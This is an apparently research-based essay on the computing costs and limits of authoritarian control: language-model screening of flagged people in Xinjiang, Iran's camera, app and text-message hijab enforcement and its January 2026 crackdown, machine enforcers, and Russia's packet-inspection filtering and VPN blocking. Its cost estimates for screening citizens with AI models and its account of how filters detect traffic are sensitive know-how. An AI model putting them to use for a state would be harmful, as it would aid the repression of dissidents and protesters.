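If a frontier model read 200,000 tokens, about the length of a long novel, on each of the 10,010 flagged people, it would cost roughly $20,000 at $10 per million tokens. Police in Jiangsu province spent more than that on one family, the Yangs, farmers who kept trying to petition Beijing over land that local officials had seized. Kang reports that, according to the criminal charges against the Yangs, stopping them cost about $37,000.

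If the frontier model is also 99 percent accurate, and its errors are independent of the first screen's, it clears all but about 100 of the innocent people and keeps nearly all of the ten threats. A third independent check would leave one false alarm. For 1.4 billion people, the second stage costs $28 million.

This result depends on the two stages making independent mistakes, but their mistakes will not be entirely independent because both stages read the same records. Let $q$ be the share of the first screen's false alarms in which the records are so misleading that any model would make the same mistake. The second stage then leaves $10{,}000 \times (q + 0.01(1-q))$ false alarms. The last column below assumes that an investigator spends two days on each remaining person and works 220 days a year.

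| Screening of a million people | False alarms left | Flagged people who are real threats | Investigators needed for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First screen only | 10,000 | 0.1% | 91 |
| Second model, independent mistakes | 100 | 9% | 1 |
| Second model, $q$ = 10% | 1,090 | 0.9% | 10 |
| Second model, $q$ = 50% | 5,050 | 0.2% | 46 |

Nobody outside the police can know $q$, and it will vary with the rule that triggered the alarm. A model that reads a whole file should easily clear a man who drives his father's car, or a household whose electricity use rose because of a new heater. Xinjiang's if-then rules probably produced many alarms like these, and a modern language model could have removed a lot of them. It would do worse with borrowed identity papers, because the records would still list one person's movements under another's name.

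The cascade is therefore a good answer to the problem of rarity. Even when half of the false alarms get through, it halves the investigators' work for $20,000. The regime must still weigh false alarms against missed threats, but that choice is much easier with 100 false alarms than with 10,000.

### What no model can supply

The cascade does not answer the other two objections as well, because both concern what goes into the records. Before the ministry can train a model or check that it is 99 percent accurate, it needs examples of people who turned out to be threats or harmless. With ten threats in a million people, there are few examples to test on. A system that catches ten known organisers out of ten in a test could still have a true catch rate as low as 74 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Detention makes the shortage worse, because if the police lock a man up in June,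 they never find out whether he would have done anything in July.

Officials also enter false information in the files. One who worked with the Xinjiang platform told Human Rights Watch that after arrest quotas arrived, his colleagues began detaining people at random, including drunkards and people who argued with neighbours, and accusing them of extremism. Later, when the platform lost track of a villager, they would ask whether he had been working in the fields, and if he said yes, they would record that everything was fine. The app scored officials on how well they completed their tasks, which gave them a reason to fill in the forms even if they had checked nothing. A model trained on these entries would learn patterns produced by quotas and tired officials.

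Changing behaviour to avoid surveillance protects people less than it seems to, because avoidance leaves a trace too. Xinjiang's platform flagged people who repeatedly switched off their phones or dropped out of sight. But people do both for innocent reasons, so searching for gaps adds false alarms. Records also don't contain plans made face to face or decisions people have not yet made. Many of those who held up blank sheets of paper in November 2022 had probably not planned to protest a week earlier.

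A better model would not have saved Ms. T either. It would have identified the caller as her sister, but the police questioned Ms. T about her sister precisely because her sister lived abroad. When the police treat ordinary family ties as suspicious, a more accurate model helps them apply that rule more thoroughly.

### A regime that accepts false alarms

All of this assumes that the regime minds arresting the wrong people, and in Xinjiang it apparently didn't mind much. Nureli Abliz, an engineer who had worked for the regional government, told Kang that officials "thought it better to grab thousands of innocents" than to miss one criminal. Holding a million people out of 13 million means detaining one in 13, far more than any plausible number of violent plotters. The platform didn't need to be accurate to give the campaign lists of names and an official reason for each.

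False alarms can still cause trouble for the state, depending on who suffers them. In Xinjiang they fell mainly on a minority with little means of pushing back. Covid restrictions fell on everyone, and Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that arbitrary red codes and similar grievances fed the protests of late 2022. Beijing dropped most of the controls that December but still detained some of the protesters. Mass detention also wears out the people who run it. The official who spoke to Human Rights Watch said "everyone wants to leave", and Kang describes a young policeman who had forced many people into the camps before the platform flagged him too.

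The political scientist Minxin Pei argues in *The Sentinel State*, a book he discussed with Cheung (2024), that China's control depends less on face recognition than on the Communist Party's network of people. Xinjiang fits his argument, since the platform there needed several hundred thousand officials to collect its data and act on its flags.

### Fear as a substitute for monitoring

A regime can also gain from surveillance it never carries out, because people who think an algorithm reads every message will censor themselves even if none does. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching.

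In *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*, Xu (2023) randomly assigned more than 500 students at two Chinese universities to read about digital surveillance on campus, surveillance by human informers, or neither. Reading about either kind made students less willing to protest and to express political views. They were less willing to protest mainly because they expected fewer others to join in. Reading about informers also damaged their trust in each other and in the regime, while reading about digital surveillance did so only slightly.

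These are stated intentions, from students who may have been careful about what they admitted. Xu looked for the same pattern in a national survey that was under way in August 2015, when explosions in the port of Tianjin killed 173 people and online censorship rose sharply. People interviewed just afterwards felt less confident about speaking freely and petitioning the government, though the disaster itself could explain some of that.

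If the finding holds, software has a political advantage over informers because cameras and databases frighten people without making them suspect their friends. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, needed over 90,000 employees and nearly 170,000 informers to watch one small country, and people hated it for intruding on their lives. But the bluff can fail once people see the surveillance system abused, as they did in Henan. *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?* (2025) found in survey experiments that people support surveillance less when they know the state uses it for political control.

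### Whether surveillance reduces protest

The strongest evidence comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which combines Chinese police contracts for facial-recognition AI with counts of unrest from GDELT, a database of events in the news. Police buy more AI after unrest, so simply comparing protests in places with more and less of it would mislead. The researchers instead tested whether weather that makes protest more likely, for reasons unrelated to the police, led to less unrest where police had already bought more AI.

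An increase of one standard deviation in past AI purchases cut the effect of protest-friendly weather on protests by about a quarter, and a similar increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras cut it by about half. Cameras alone had no effect, nor did AI bought by other government departments. The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, and its published standard error allows for anything from almost no effect to a halving. News reports also miss protests that censors hide, although the results were similar for protests, public demands and threats. Beraja and colleagues warn against concluding that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

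Even so, this is evidence that fairly old AI that needed little computing power helped to suppress protest. It does not contradict Anastasopoulos and Lian, because face recognition can help suppress protest without predicting who will become a dissident. It can identify people at a protest, and knowing this may keep others at home.

Surveillance does not necessarily make repression cheaper. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, compared Chinese counties and found that digital surveillance increased security spending and arrests of activists, and reduced spending on public goods. A government that knows who its opponents are can arrest them instead of spending money to keep everyone content. Beraja and colleagues found that police forces hired fewer officers a year after buying AI, and hired a larger share of them for desk jobs. Both findings could be true if the extra security money went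 to equipment and investigations rather than patrols.

### Compute, models or data

A lack of computing power does not stop a state from picking out dissidents. If the frontier model needs 25 times as many operations per token as the 8-billion-parameter model used for the camera estimates, about 120 H100s could read the files of 1 percent of China's population once a year. Reading everyone's file, with no first screen, would take about 12,000 H100s. These would cost $2.8 billion at the assumed price, a large sum but one that a large state could pay.

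Model quality matters more, because a capable model can clear innocent people whom a crude rule has flagged. But the task has a fixed size, and a regime would lose little by using an open-weight model a few months behind the frontier, since nearly all of the gain comes from replacing if-then rules with a capable model.

Prediction is limited by data. Ten times as much compute would not reveal whose identity card a man was carrying, correct a form that an official had falsified, or show what somebody will decide next month. For mass detention, as in Xinjiang, even bad data was enough, and the regime was limited mainly by how many officers it could recruit and keep.

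## Automated punishment in Iran

The authorities in Xinjiang needed several hundred thousand officials to act on what their computers flagged. Iran has tried to save some of that labour by punishing people through their phones, cars and bank accounts. Its main targets have been women who break the dress code by not covering their hair in public with a headscarf, or hijab.

In the summer of 2022, Iranian authorities announced that they would use facial recognition in public places, particularly to monitor women's clothing, according to Forbidden Stories, a network of investigative journalists. That September, Jina Mahsa Amini died after the morality police arrested her over her hijab. Her death set off months of protest under the slogan "Woman, Life, Freedom", and hundreds of people died in the crackdown. Because the unrest had begun with a street arrest, penalties that need no officer on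 the street became more attractive to the authorities.

### From the camera to the text message

The best evidence comes from the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2025). Iran has never let the mission's members into the country, so they work from interviews, leaked messages, official statements and video. The report describes how enforcement grew in April 2024, when police launched the "Noor plan" and sent officers nationwide to confront women without the hijab. That month the state also flew drones over Tehran and the south to look for uncovered hair, and a Tehran university reportedly installed face recognition at its gate.

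The mission obtained a copy of Nazer, a phone app for the police and for members of the public whom the state has vetted. A user who sees a bareheaded woman in a car enters the number plate, place and time. The system alerts the police and immediately texts the car's owner, warning her that she will lose the car if she ignores the message. In September 2024 an update extended the app to ambulances, taxis and public transport.

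By 2025 the texts were reaching women on foot. The UN Human Rights Council's *Consolidated findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2026) cites Iranian press reports of such messages in Tehran and Mashhad, and of messages to women's male relatives. In Isfahan, authorities reportedly combined cameras and contactless card readers with IMSI catchers, devices that imitate a phone mast so that nearby phones reveal their subscriber numbers. Because an IMSI catcher picks up every phone in the street, a person or a program must still work out which one belongs to the bareheaded woman. Some women received warnings on days when they had not left home. Such false alarms burden the state much less than they did in Xinjiang, because a wrong text takes no officer's time.

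An Isfahan official reported more than 97,500 warnings during the New Year holiday of March 2025. If all had been texts sent evenly over 13 days, the system would have sent about one every 12 seconds. By contrast, a human rights organisation cited by the mission counted at least 618 arrests under the Noor plan in all of 2024.

The evidence is strongest for the app and the text messages, because the mission has copies of both. It is weaker for face recognition, whose use the mission mostly describes as reported. Iran may be identifying many women by their number plates and phones instead.

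### What each step has to compute

In April 2025 the head of Tehran's traffic-control company said the city would add 15,000 cameras within a year. The table estimates the cost of analysing their pictures, using the same chip speeds and prices as for the American cameras. It assumes a photograph on file for each of about 90 million Iranians. The daily volumes are invented and deliberately high.

| Step | Assumed volume | Compute | What else it needs |
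|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting uncovered hair with two small models | 15,000 cameras, one frame a second | 30 A100s, about $280,000 a year | Cameras and people to maintain them |
| The same with a large vision model | 15,000 cameras, one frame every ten seconds | 80 H100s, or $4.7 million a year at 10 cents per million tokens | The same |
| Matching a face to a name | 1 million faces a day | Seven minutes a day on one H100 | Clear pictures and a national photo file |
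| Processing a Nazer report | 1 million a day | 12 database searches a second | Somebody to make the report |
| Sending a warning | 1 million a day | Almost none | A phone number for each person |
| Watching from drones | 100 drones | The same as 100 cameras | A pilot for each |

Nazer avoids most of the image analysis by relying on volunteers. A volunteer can tell a hood from a headscarf at dusk, which a small model may be unable to do, and types in the plate number, which then needs only a database lookup. But the state has to recruit the volunteers. In October 2025 a Tehran official announced plans to activate 80,000 "trained personnel" to enforce the dress code, which suggests that the cameras and texts had not been enough.

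### Penalties that need almost no compute

Once the state has identified someone, it can punish her by changing an entry in a database. Suppose Iran kept a list of a million penalised people and checked it at every bank payment, border crossing and phone connection. At 20 checks a day for each of its 90 million people, that would be about 21,000 checks a second, roughly a quarter of the load estimated for China's health codes. At 200 bytes a person, the list would take up 200 megabytes, which would fit on a phone.

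Iran has used several of these penalties, though often through a court or a local prosecutor rather than one central list. Most women sentenced over the hijab in late 2024 received fines, and at least one lost her bank account. In 2025 women without the hijab also had trouble getting service at banks and post offices. Courts can also ban travel. In February 2026 one sentenced the Nobel laureate Narges Mohammadi to prison and barred her from travelling for two years.

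The state also punishes critics by cutting off their phone service, which only requires the phone company to mark a number as inactive. A member of the UN mission told UN News (2025) that the authorities had confiscated SIM cards, particularly from human rights defenders, and shut down Instagram accounts. Ghazi, in *Iranians Say SIM Card Cutoffs Have Become A Tool To Punish Critics*, calls cutting off a SIM card one of the state's more effective penalties, with effects well beyond the loss of phone service. People can also lose access to bank codes and work messages sent to that number.

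Taking a car is harder because the police have to store it. In May 2025 the police texted a woman that they had identified her without the hijab for the fifth time. She had 48 hours to arrange on the police website for her car to be held for two weeks in a police-designated car park. If she didn't, the police would seize it. This left most of the work to her, but the car still needed a parking space. Taking 1,000 cars a day for two weeks each would fill 14,000 parking spaces, or about 35 hectares.

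Shopkeepers do some of the enforcing too. Iranian media reported that the authorities closed more than 50 cafes, restaurants, wedding halls and shops between late June and early September 2025 for serving women who were not wearing the hijab. Closing one cafe frightens the owners of many others, who then police their customers without pay.

Politics has limited the penalties more than a lack of computing power has. A new "hijab and chastity" law would have allowed fines of up to $12,000 and prison terms of up to ten years, and expanded electronic surveillance. In December 2024, the day after it was due to take effect, Iran's Supreme National Security Council announced the law's suspension. The following May, the speaker of parliament said the council had formally told parliament not to bring it into force. The mission's papers don't establish the reason for the suspension. Presumably the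 government feared the reaction, since it already had the app and the text messages and could easily have sent out the fines.

### Why an arrest is expensive

Arrest is different because someone has to go and get the person. Ynetnews' *Iran’s crackdown continues* describes agents arriving in about six cars at 2 a.m. on January 16, 2026, to arrest two sisters who had joined a protest the week before. If each car carried four agents and the job took three hours, the arrests took 72 hours of work, or 36 for each sister. At that rate, 50,000 arrests would take 1.8 million hours, or about 4,300 agents working 60-hour weeks for seven weeks. Guarding 50,000 people at once, with one guard on duty for every ten of them and three shifts a day, would take another 15,000 people.

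Most arrests probably take less labor, especially those made in a crowd. But even if each arrest took a quarter of the labor, the state would need thousands of people willing to make arrests for weeks. Better detection does not reduce that number, and may raise it by producing longer lists of people to arrest.

### The uprising of January 2026

The protests began on December 28, 2025, in Tehran's Grand Bazaar, over prices and living conditions. Protesters soon demanded new leaders, and the protests spread to all 31 provinces. The UN mission reports that millions of people took to the streets, and *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* calls the protests the largest since the 1979 revolution.

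On the evening of January 8, the government cut off the internet, mobile phones and landlines nationwide. Killings increased sharply soon after, according to reports that the mission considers credible. The next day the National Security Council reportedly ordered security forces to crack down "without any restraint". Witnesses in Tehran and nearby cities saw them fire on crowds with shotguns, rifles and heavy machine guns. The mission also reviewed footage of people, apparently protesters, burning vehicles and wrecking a mosque.

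Estimates of the dead differ by a factor of ten:

| Who made the estimate | Deaths | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's Foundation of Martyrs, a state body | 3,117, including security forces | January 21 |
| Iranian government's list of names | 3,038 | By September |
| HRANA, a human rights news agency | More than 7,000, at least 200 of them security forces | Late February |
| Estimates collected in a country bulletin | About 12,000 to 20,000 | Mid-January |
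| Early estimates that The Markaz Review repeats | More than 30,000 in 48 hours | January |

The government's list appears in UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026), a recording in which the mission's chair told the Human Rights Council that the true toll might be significantly higher. The fourth row comes from *IRN Country Bulletin Protests of December 2025 to January 2026*, which also reports that one news agency had confirmed 6,221 deaths by January 28 and was investigating another 17,091. The Markaz Review gives the highest figure, and *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* also says the toll may have exceeded 30,000.

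The lower figures are probably too low because they count only identified people, and the blackout made it difficult to identify the dead. No published list supports the highest figures. A forensic doctor said on state television that over 900 bodies had reached a single morgue south of Tehran between January 8 and 11, nearly a third of the government's figure for the whole country. Either the deaths were heavily concentrated around the capital or the official total omits many people.

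State media confirmed 3,000 arrests. Iran Human Rights' *Iran Protests* (2026) estimated at least 40,000 by January 29, and a group that the UN mission considers credible put the number above 50,000 by the end of February. By mid-February Iran's judiciary had referred 10,538 people for prosecution. The mission's chair reported in September that the state had executed at least 29 men over the protests since March, five of them in public.

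### What the cameras did

Cameras didn't prevent the uprising. Iran had announced face recognition more than three years earlier and had been expanding Tehran's camera network for months. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* concludes that the regime survived through extreme violence rather than technology. That is right about January, but nobody can count the protests that cameras discouraged before then. Face recognition did reduce unrest in the Chinese cities that Beraja and colleagues studied. The two findings are compatible if cameras deter small protests, where each person expects to be noticed, but lose much of their effect once a crowd is too big to punish.

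Assuming two million people took part, 50,000 arrests would give each person a one in 40 chance of arrest. If there were only 10,000 protesters, the same police could arrest everyone. Administrative penalties aren't limited by police numbers, because a state can cut off two million SIM cards as easily as two. But a fine arrives too late to disperse a protest, and people prepared to risk gunfire are unlikely to go home because their car was impounded. The blackout also stopped the warnings, since a woman whose phone has no signal can't receive a text.

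The cameras were more useful after the protests. According to an activist quoted by CBS News, authorities went through footage from street cameras, shops and drones to trace protesters to their homes and workplaces, and arrested them there. Gulf News' *Drones, automation and speed* reports, citing CNN, that the police used drones to find people who had only chanted slogans from their homes. Iranian cybersecurity researcher Nima Fatemi told The Markaz Review that the evidence points to the use of FindFace, a Russian face-recognition program, though nobody can verify this on the ground.

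Searching the footage would have been cheap. Fifty thousand cameras recording one frame a second for six hours on each of two nights would produce about 2.2 billion frames. The small detector from the American example could scan them in 600 hours on an A100, for about $640. Matching half a billion faces against every Iranian would take one H100 a little over two days and cost about $110. Collecting recordings from thousands of shopkeepers would cost far more than the computing. The matches would be poor where people wore masks or the street was dark.

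The authorities also used older methods. They arrested wounded protesters in hospitals and some of the staff who treated them. In RFE/RL's *Iranians Living Under Virtual Lockdown After Deadly Protests*, a man who left Iran on January 17 said that armed forces were stopping cars at random and making people unlock their phones.

American and Israeli airstrikes that began on February 28 killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei and the head of the Revolutionary Guard, the force that protects the political system. The state survived and used the war to justify more repression. In October, Reuters' *Iran's wartime hunt for protesters at home and abroad* (2026) reported that the regime was still pursuing protesters. *Iran's Regime Deploys 60,000 Security Forces in Tehran* (Miller, 2026), published on an opposition site, reported in November that 60,000 security personnel were on full alert in the capital.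 That figure may be too high, but the regime clearly still needs security forces on duty despite its cameras.

### A million police machines

*Democracy Dies in Data Centers*, an essay on the website of Georgetown University's security studies journal, argues that an authoritarian government lasts as long as its coercive forces are strong and support it. It says unmanned vehicles would be cheap, effective and loyal weapons against protesters.

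A million machines would give Iran one for every 90 people. The simplest design puts an H100 in each. The chip performs about 300 trillion operations a second in practice, so it could run the 8-billion-parameter vision model on 19 frames a second at 1,000 tokens a frame, enough to follow a moving crowd. At an assumed $30,000 each, the chips would cost $30 billion, several times Iran's yearly military budget before the war, which was around $8 billion by outside estimates.

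The world makes enough chips for this. Nvidia's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company had shipped six million of its newest GPUs in four quarters, counting the two halves of each package separately. A million H100s would be about a sixth of that number. The newer chips are faster and sales have grown since, so the same computing power would take a noticeable but modest share of a year's supply. A country under sanctions would struggle to buy even that much.

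However, an H100 would be a bad choice for the machine itself. It draws up to 700 watts, which would empty a police drone's 250-watt-hour battery in about 20 minutes even if the drone never took off. Robots use smaller computers, such as Nvidia's Jetson Thor, which went on sale in 2025 at about $3,500. It draws at most 130 watts and has perhaps a quarter of an H100's computing power. Alternatively, the machines could send video to a data centre and share its chips, since only active machines would need them.

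| Computing for a million machines | Cost of chips | Power at full load |
|---|---|---|
| An H100 in each | $30 billion | 700 megawatts |
| A robot computer in each | $3.5 billion | 130 megawatts |
| Shared H100s, one for every ten machines | $3 billion | 70 megawatts |

Sharing computing power is cheapest, but every machine then depends on a radio link that opponents can jam and that the state must keep running during its own blackout.

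The robots' bodies cost more than the computing. At an assumed $20,000 each, a million walking robots would cost $20 billion, and manufacturers shipped only somewhat more than 10,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2025. If output doubled every year, they would build the millionth in 2031. Drones are far easier to get. Ukraine alone reported making over two million in 2024. But if a small drone flies for half an hour and then charges for an hour, a million of them would keep only about 330,000 in the air at a time.

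### What the machines can do in late 2026

Drones can already patrol, film, follow a person and carry explosives. In Ukraine, software often steers a drone over the last stretch to a target its pilot has chosen, so it still hits when jamming breaks the radio link. Ground robots there carry supplies and wounded soldiers, and some carry guns that a person fires remotely. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its drones and ground robots without any infantry present. *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* says that China has invested in police robots that could target dissidents, but concedes that robotics lags behind other AI.

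Arresting the two sisters would be much harder for a machine. It would have to get into the house, find the right people, make them hand over their passwords and take them away without killing anyone. No police force is known to have machines that can do this unaided. Firing into a crowd takes much less skill and very little computing, because the machine does not have to tell people apart. Machines could therefore take over firing into crowds first, which is also the job soldiers are most likely to refuse.

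### Whether regimes fall when soldiers refuse

Events in Iran, Tunisia and Egypt support the essay's argument. In February 1979 the Shah's army declared itself neutral, and the monarchy collapsed the same day. In 2011 the Tunisian and Egyptian armies would not shoot protesters on the scale needed to save their presidents, and both men left office.

But refusal does not always bring a regime down. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army replaced him, and enough other units obeyed to suppress the protests. Refusal can also result from a regime's collapse, since officers who think a ruler is finished have good reason not to shoot for him. The cases above therefore can't show how many of those rulers would have survived with obedient machines.

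A regime can survive without the obedience of all its forces. Suppose it has 200,000 armed men and needs 60,000 to hold the capital. It can survive if 70 percent of them refuse. If machines do half the work, it needs only 30,000 men and can survive if 85 percent refuse. Machines could therefore make a difference well before any state has a million of them. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* reports that Iran used foreign Shia militias in January. Using outsiders with no ties to the crowd is an older way for a regime to protect itself against refusal by its own men.

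Machines also need people to maintain and control them. If one technician looked after 50 machines, a million would need 20,000 technicians, along with programmers, commanders and whoever holds the codes. Those people can also refuse orders, sell access, or use the machines to seize power. A ruler who fears his soldiers would be replacing a large group that might disobey with a small one that could overthrow him more easily. The machines' software would also be a target for hackers.

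In Iran, loyal force mattered more than detection to the regime's survival during an uprising. Surveillance matters more in ordinary years, when it keeps small protests from growing and a text message can replace a patrol. Machine enforcers would therefore be more dangerous than better surveillance, though the countries with the chips and factories to build them first aren't necessarily those most threatened by unrest at home.

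## Blocking and reopening the internet in Russia

Iran's blackout in January 2026 took hardly any computing power, because the state only had to make phone and internet companies stop carrying traffic. A government that wants its banks, shops and ministries to stay online has a harder job, because it has to inspect traffic as it crosses the network and block only part of it. Russia has been building equipment for this since 2019, and in 2025 and 2026 it used that equipment against messaging services with tens of millions of Russian users.

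### How a network filters traffic

Data crosses the internet in packets of up to about 1,500 bytes, each labelled with the numeric addresses of its sender and destination. To load a website, a phone first looks up the site's address in a directory, the Domain Name System. The simplest way to block a site is to tamper with this directory. Russia runs its own directory, and in February 2026 YouTube, Facebook and large foreign news sites disappeared from it, according to Mediazona's *Russia’s internet censorship in 2026* (2026). This made little practical difference, because other methods already blocked most of these sites and users could switch to a foreign directory.

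Operators can also check each packet's destination against a list of banned addresses. This takes one lookup in memory, but it can also block unrelated services, which often share addresses at a cloud company. When Russia tried to block Telegram in 2018, the service kept moving between cloud servers. The regulator, Roskomnadzor, gave up after blacklisting millions of addresses at Amazon and other hosts, which disrupted other services, including internet-connected water boilers.

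Deep packet inspection examines the contents of packets as well as their addresses. Most traffic is encrypted, so the equipment examines how a connection begins. Secure web connections usually start with an unencrypted message that includes the site's name, and many other tools start with messages of a recognisable length and layout. A virtual private network (VPN) encrypts everything a user sends and passes it through a server elsewhere. This hides the sites the user visits, but the first messages of the connection may reveal that it is a VPN. Once the equipment recognises a connection, it can block it by dropping its packets, or throttle it by delaying or discarding some of them, so that calls break up and videos stall.

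All of this has to happen as fast as the packets arrive. Russian internet traffic averaged 30 terabits a second in 2024, according to industry sources cited in Rodeheffer's *Russia Continues Creation of Sovereign National Internet*. At an assumed 800 bytes a packet, that is 4.7 billion packets a second. Running the 8-billion-parameter model from the camera estimates over every byte would take about 50 million H100s, and most of those bytes would be encrypted, so the model couldn't interpret them.

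Filters therefore use tests that need very little computation, and apply them mainly to the first few packets of a connection. If the average connection carries 100 kilobytes, Russia has about 37 million new connections a second. Ten thousand operations on each would come to 375 billion operations a second, about a thousandth of what one H100 can sustain. Moving the packets through memory without delaying them is the bigger job, so operators use specialised network hardware in thousands of places rather than one large data centre.

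China has shown that a simple test can be useful. *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic*, a peer-reviewed 2023 paper by Mingshi Wu and nine colleagues, found that the firewall looks for connections whose first packet resembles random noise. It counts how many of the packet's bits are 1s and checks for readable text or a familiar protocol. On traffic at an American university, the rule would have wrongly blocked about 0.6 percent of ordinary connections. At that rate, if loading a page opened 50 connections, about one page in four would lose at least one. China limited the damage by applying the rule only to certain foreign data centres and blocking only about a quarter of the connections that matched.

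### Russia's boxes and what they cost

A 2019 law made every Russian internet provider install inspection boxes, known by the Russian initials TSPU, which only Roskomnadzor controls. Rodeheffer writes that they covered about 80 percent of traffic in 2023 and now cover nearly all of it. The digital ministry wants to raise their capacity 2.5-fold to 954 terabits a second by 2030. That implies a current capacity of about 380 terabits a second, nearly 13 times the average traffic in 2024.

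Even so, the boxes sometimes fail to keep up. Free Russia Forum's *Russia’s Ministry of Digital Development plans to expand the capacity* (2026), citing the newspaper Kommersant, reports that many blocked sites became accessible on the night of March 22–23, 2026. Some boxes have less capacity than others, and when one is overloaded, it lets traffic through unfiltered. Traffic also peaks well above its average, and complicated filtering rules probably reduce how much traffic a box can handle. In this case, a shortage of computing power reopened blocked sites for one night. The state could set overloaded boxes to drop traffic instead, but on busy evenings that would cut off banks as well.

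Funding for internet filtering has grown quickly. CNews' *На оборудование для блокировок интернета денег не пожалели. Бюджет увеличен вдвое* (2026) compares the draft budget for filtering with an earlier plan for the same three years, and Псковская Лента Новостей's *Роскомнадзор внедрил ИИ для блокировки интернет-трафика, потратив более 2 млрд рублей* reports the extra money for 2026. The dollar figures below use the spring 2026 rate of about 75 rubles to the dollar, and some rows may overlap.

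| Spending | Rubles | Dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering system, 2027–29, draft budget | 59.6 billion | $795 million |
| The same years in the earlier plan | 31.9 billion | $425 million |
| Extra money for the boxes in 2026 | over 10 billion | over $133 million |
| Expansion to 954 terabits a second by 2030 | 15 billion | $200 million |
| Machine-learning filter | 2.27 billion | $30 million |

The new budget is less than two dollars a year per inhabitant. bne IntelliNews' *Kremlin to use taxes to take control of RuNet* puts the cost of the expansion at 83.7 billion rubles, but that figure probably covers a wider federal project.

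The hardware is fairly ordinary. CNews' *Компания, отвечающая за блокировки Рунета, готовится к расширению* (2026) reported in June that the company supplying the boxes was spending 1.31 billion rubles on Russian-made servers with Intel Xeon processors. That would buy about 1,200 servers at an assumed $15,000 each. Some may be for other work, but the purchase is consistent with a system that runs on server processors rather than GPUs.

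Storing traffic would be far more expensive than filtering it. Rodeheffer reports that since January 2026 operators must keep users' texts, audio and video for three years, up from six months. Three years of all Russian traffic at the 2024 rate would take up 355 million terabytes, and the hard drives would cost about $21 billion at the prices used for the Israeli call archive. Operators presumably keep only a small part of this traffic.

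### Blocking messengers and VPNs

In August 2025 Roskomnadzor began blocking voice calls on Telegram and WhatsApp, officially to fight phone fraud. By late November it was throttling WhatsApp nationwide, and in February 2026 it tightened restrictions on Telegram, which has more than 95 million Russian users according to *Rosja przyspiesza blokadę internetu* (Domańska and Wiśniewska, 2026). The authorities want people to move to Max, a state-backed messenger. Mediazona reports that officials have been buying separate phones just to install Max, and that a technical analysis in March found that the app checked whether users had a VPN switched on.

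VPNs are the obvious way round these blocks. Since 2017, Russian law has required VPN providers to block the sites on the state's list or be blocked themselves, according to Meduza's *Russia has spent a decade trying to stop people from bypassing internet* (2026). Roskomnadzor could block 469 VPN services by March 2026, up 70 percent in a year. It aims to block 92 percent of them by 2030, according to TechRadar's *Russia's censor body Roskomnadzor wants to block 92 percent of VPN apps*. But providers can get a blocked VPN working again. When the boxes began disrupting a popular VPN protocol in late 2025, most providers sent their users new settings.

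Several of the state's other measures need almost no computing. In March 2026 the digital minister told more than twenty large internet companies to refuse service to VPN users by April 15 or risk losing their official accreditation. The companies only have to compare a visitor's address with lists and run a few checks in their apps. The Straits Times' *Two phones and an app* (2026) describes an interior designer in Moscow who turns her VPN on to message friends abroad and off to buy a train ticket. Apple has removed VPN apps from its Russian store almost every month at Roskomnadzor's request.

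The government also considered using price and scarcity. It told mobile operators to charge for foreign traffic above 15 gigabytes a month but later postponed the plan, according to АПН's *Минцифры РФ готовится к дальнейшим ограничениям зарубежного интернета в России* (2026). www1.ru's *Operators Freeze Expansion of Channels to Europe* (2026) reported that operators had stopped adding cross-border capacity, expecting a shortage to slow VPN traffic. Both measures would also slow ordinary foreign services, and the Russian platforms worry about losing visitors who keep their VPNs on.

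### Turning off the mobile internet

Russia has also made mobile shutdowns routine. Officials cite Ukrainian drones, although Mediazona notes that strikes continue in the south despite the shutdowns. In March 2026 central Moscow had no mobile internet for nearly three weeks, after the FSB security service gave operators lists of base stations to disable. A VPN provider counted 80 disruptions in 36 regions between September 15 and October 20 (Pedler, 2026, *Map shows scale of Russia's growing internet crackdown*). The count is probably rough, since the provider depends on customers' reports and has a commercial interest in the subject.

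The economic damage from shutdowns is much larger than the cost of filtering. Russia's GDP is a little over 200 trillion rubles a year, or about 550 billion a day. A national shutdown that cut output by 1 percent would cost as much in eleven days as the filtering budget for three years. Top10VPN, a review site that estimates shutdown costs every year, put Russia's 2025 losses at about $12 billion, or 15 times that budget. Its method may exaggerate, because it cannot easily account for purchases that people postpone. But the losses are large enough to create opposition where the Kremlin rarely meets it. The Irish Times' *‘Nothing works’* (2026) lists pro-war reporters and regional governors among the critics.

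The state uses whitelists to limit this cost. They let phones reach approved services during a shutdown, initially 57 websites that included government portals, banks, marketplaces and Max. A whitelist takes less computing than any other filter, since the equipment checks each destination against a short list and drops everything else. It also blocks VPN servers unless they can pass for an approved service.

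The whitelist also gives the FSB leverage over businesses. The FSB demanded that several large banks install its interception equipment, and those that failed to comply lost their place on the list. But a permanent whitelist would cut Russian companies off from foreign software, suppliers and customers, and this economic damage seems to be the main reason the state has not imposed one.

### The filters that China exports

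In September 2025, more than 500 gigabytes of internal files leaked from Geedge Networks, a Chinese firm, and a partner laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Geedge's chief scientist, Fang Binxing, helped create China's national firewall. Wu writes in *Geedge & MESA Leak* that the firm serves Xinjiang and other Chinese regions as well as foreign governments. Its main product, the Tiangou Secure Gateway, is a device for inspecting a country's internet traffic.

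Ablove, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak*, used the leaked code to build and run their own copy of the product. They identified the protocols it can read and the format of its blocking rules. They also recognised the same software in China's firewall by its oddities, such as a home-made random number generator. Risky Business' *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall* describes the software as one of three known filters there.

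Much of the product's work is reading headers, matching them against rules and writing logs. Lantern, a developer of circumvention software that has catalogued the leak, notes that the system extracts senders' and recipients' addresses from email. At a site in Pakistan, 25 to 32 percent of mail sessions switched to encryption, which left their address fields empty. Geedge's engineers could not recover the addresses, so they added a field that recorded the encryption. Lantern also found that the software, like the Russian boxes, skips inspection when new connections arrive too fast for its processors.

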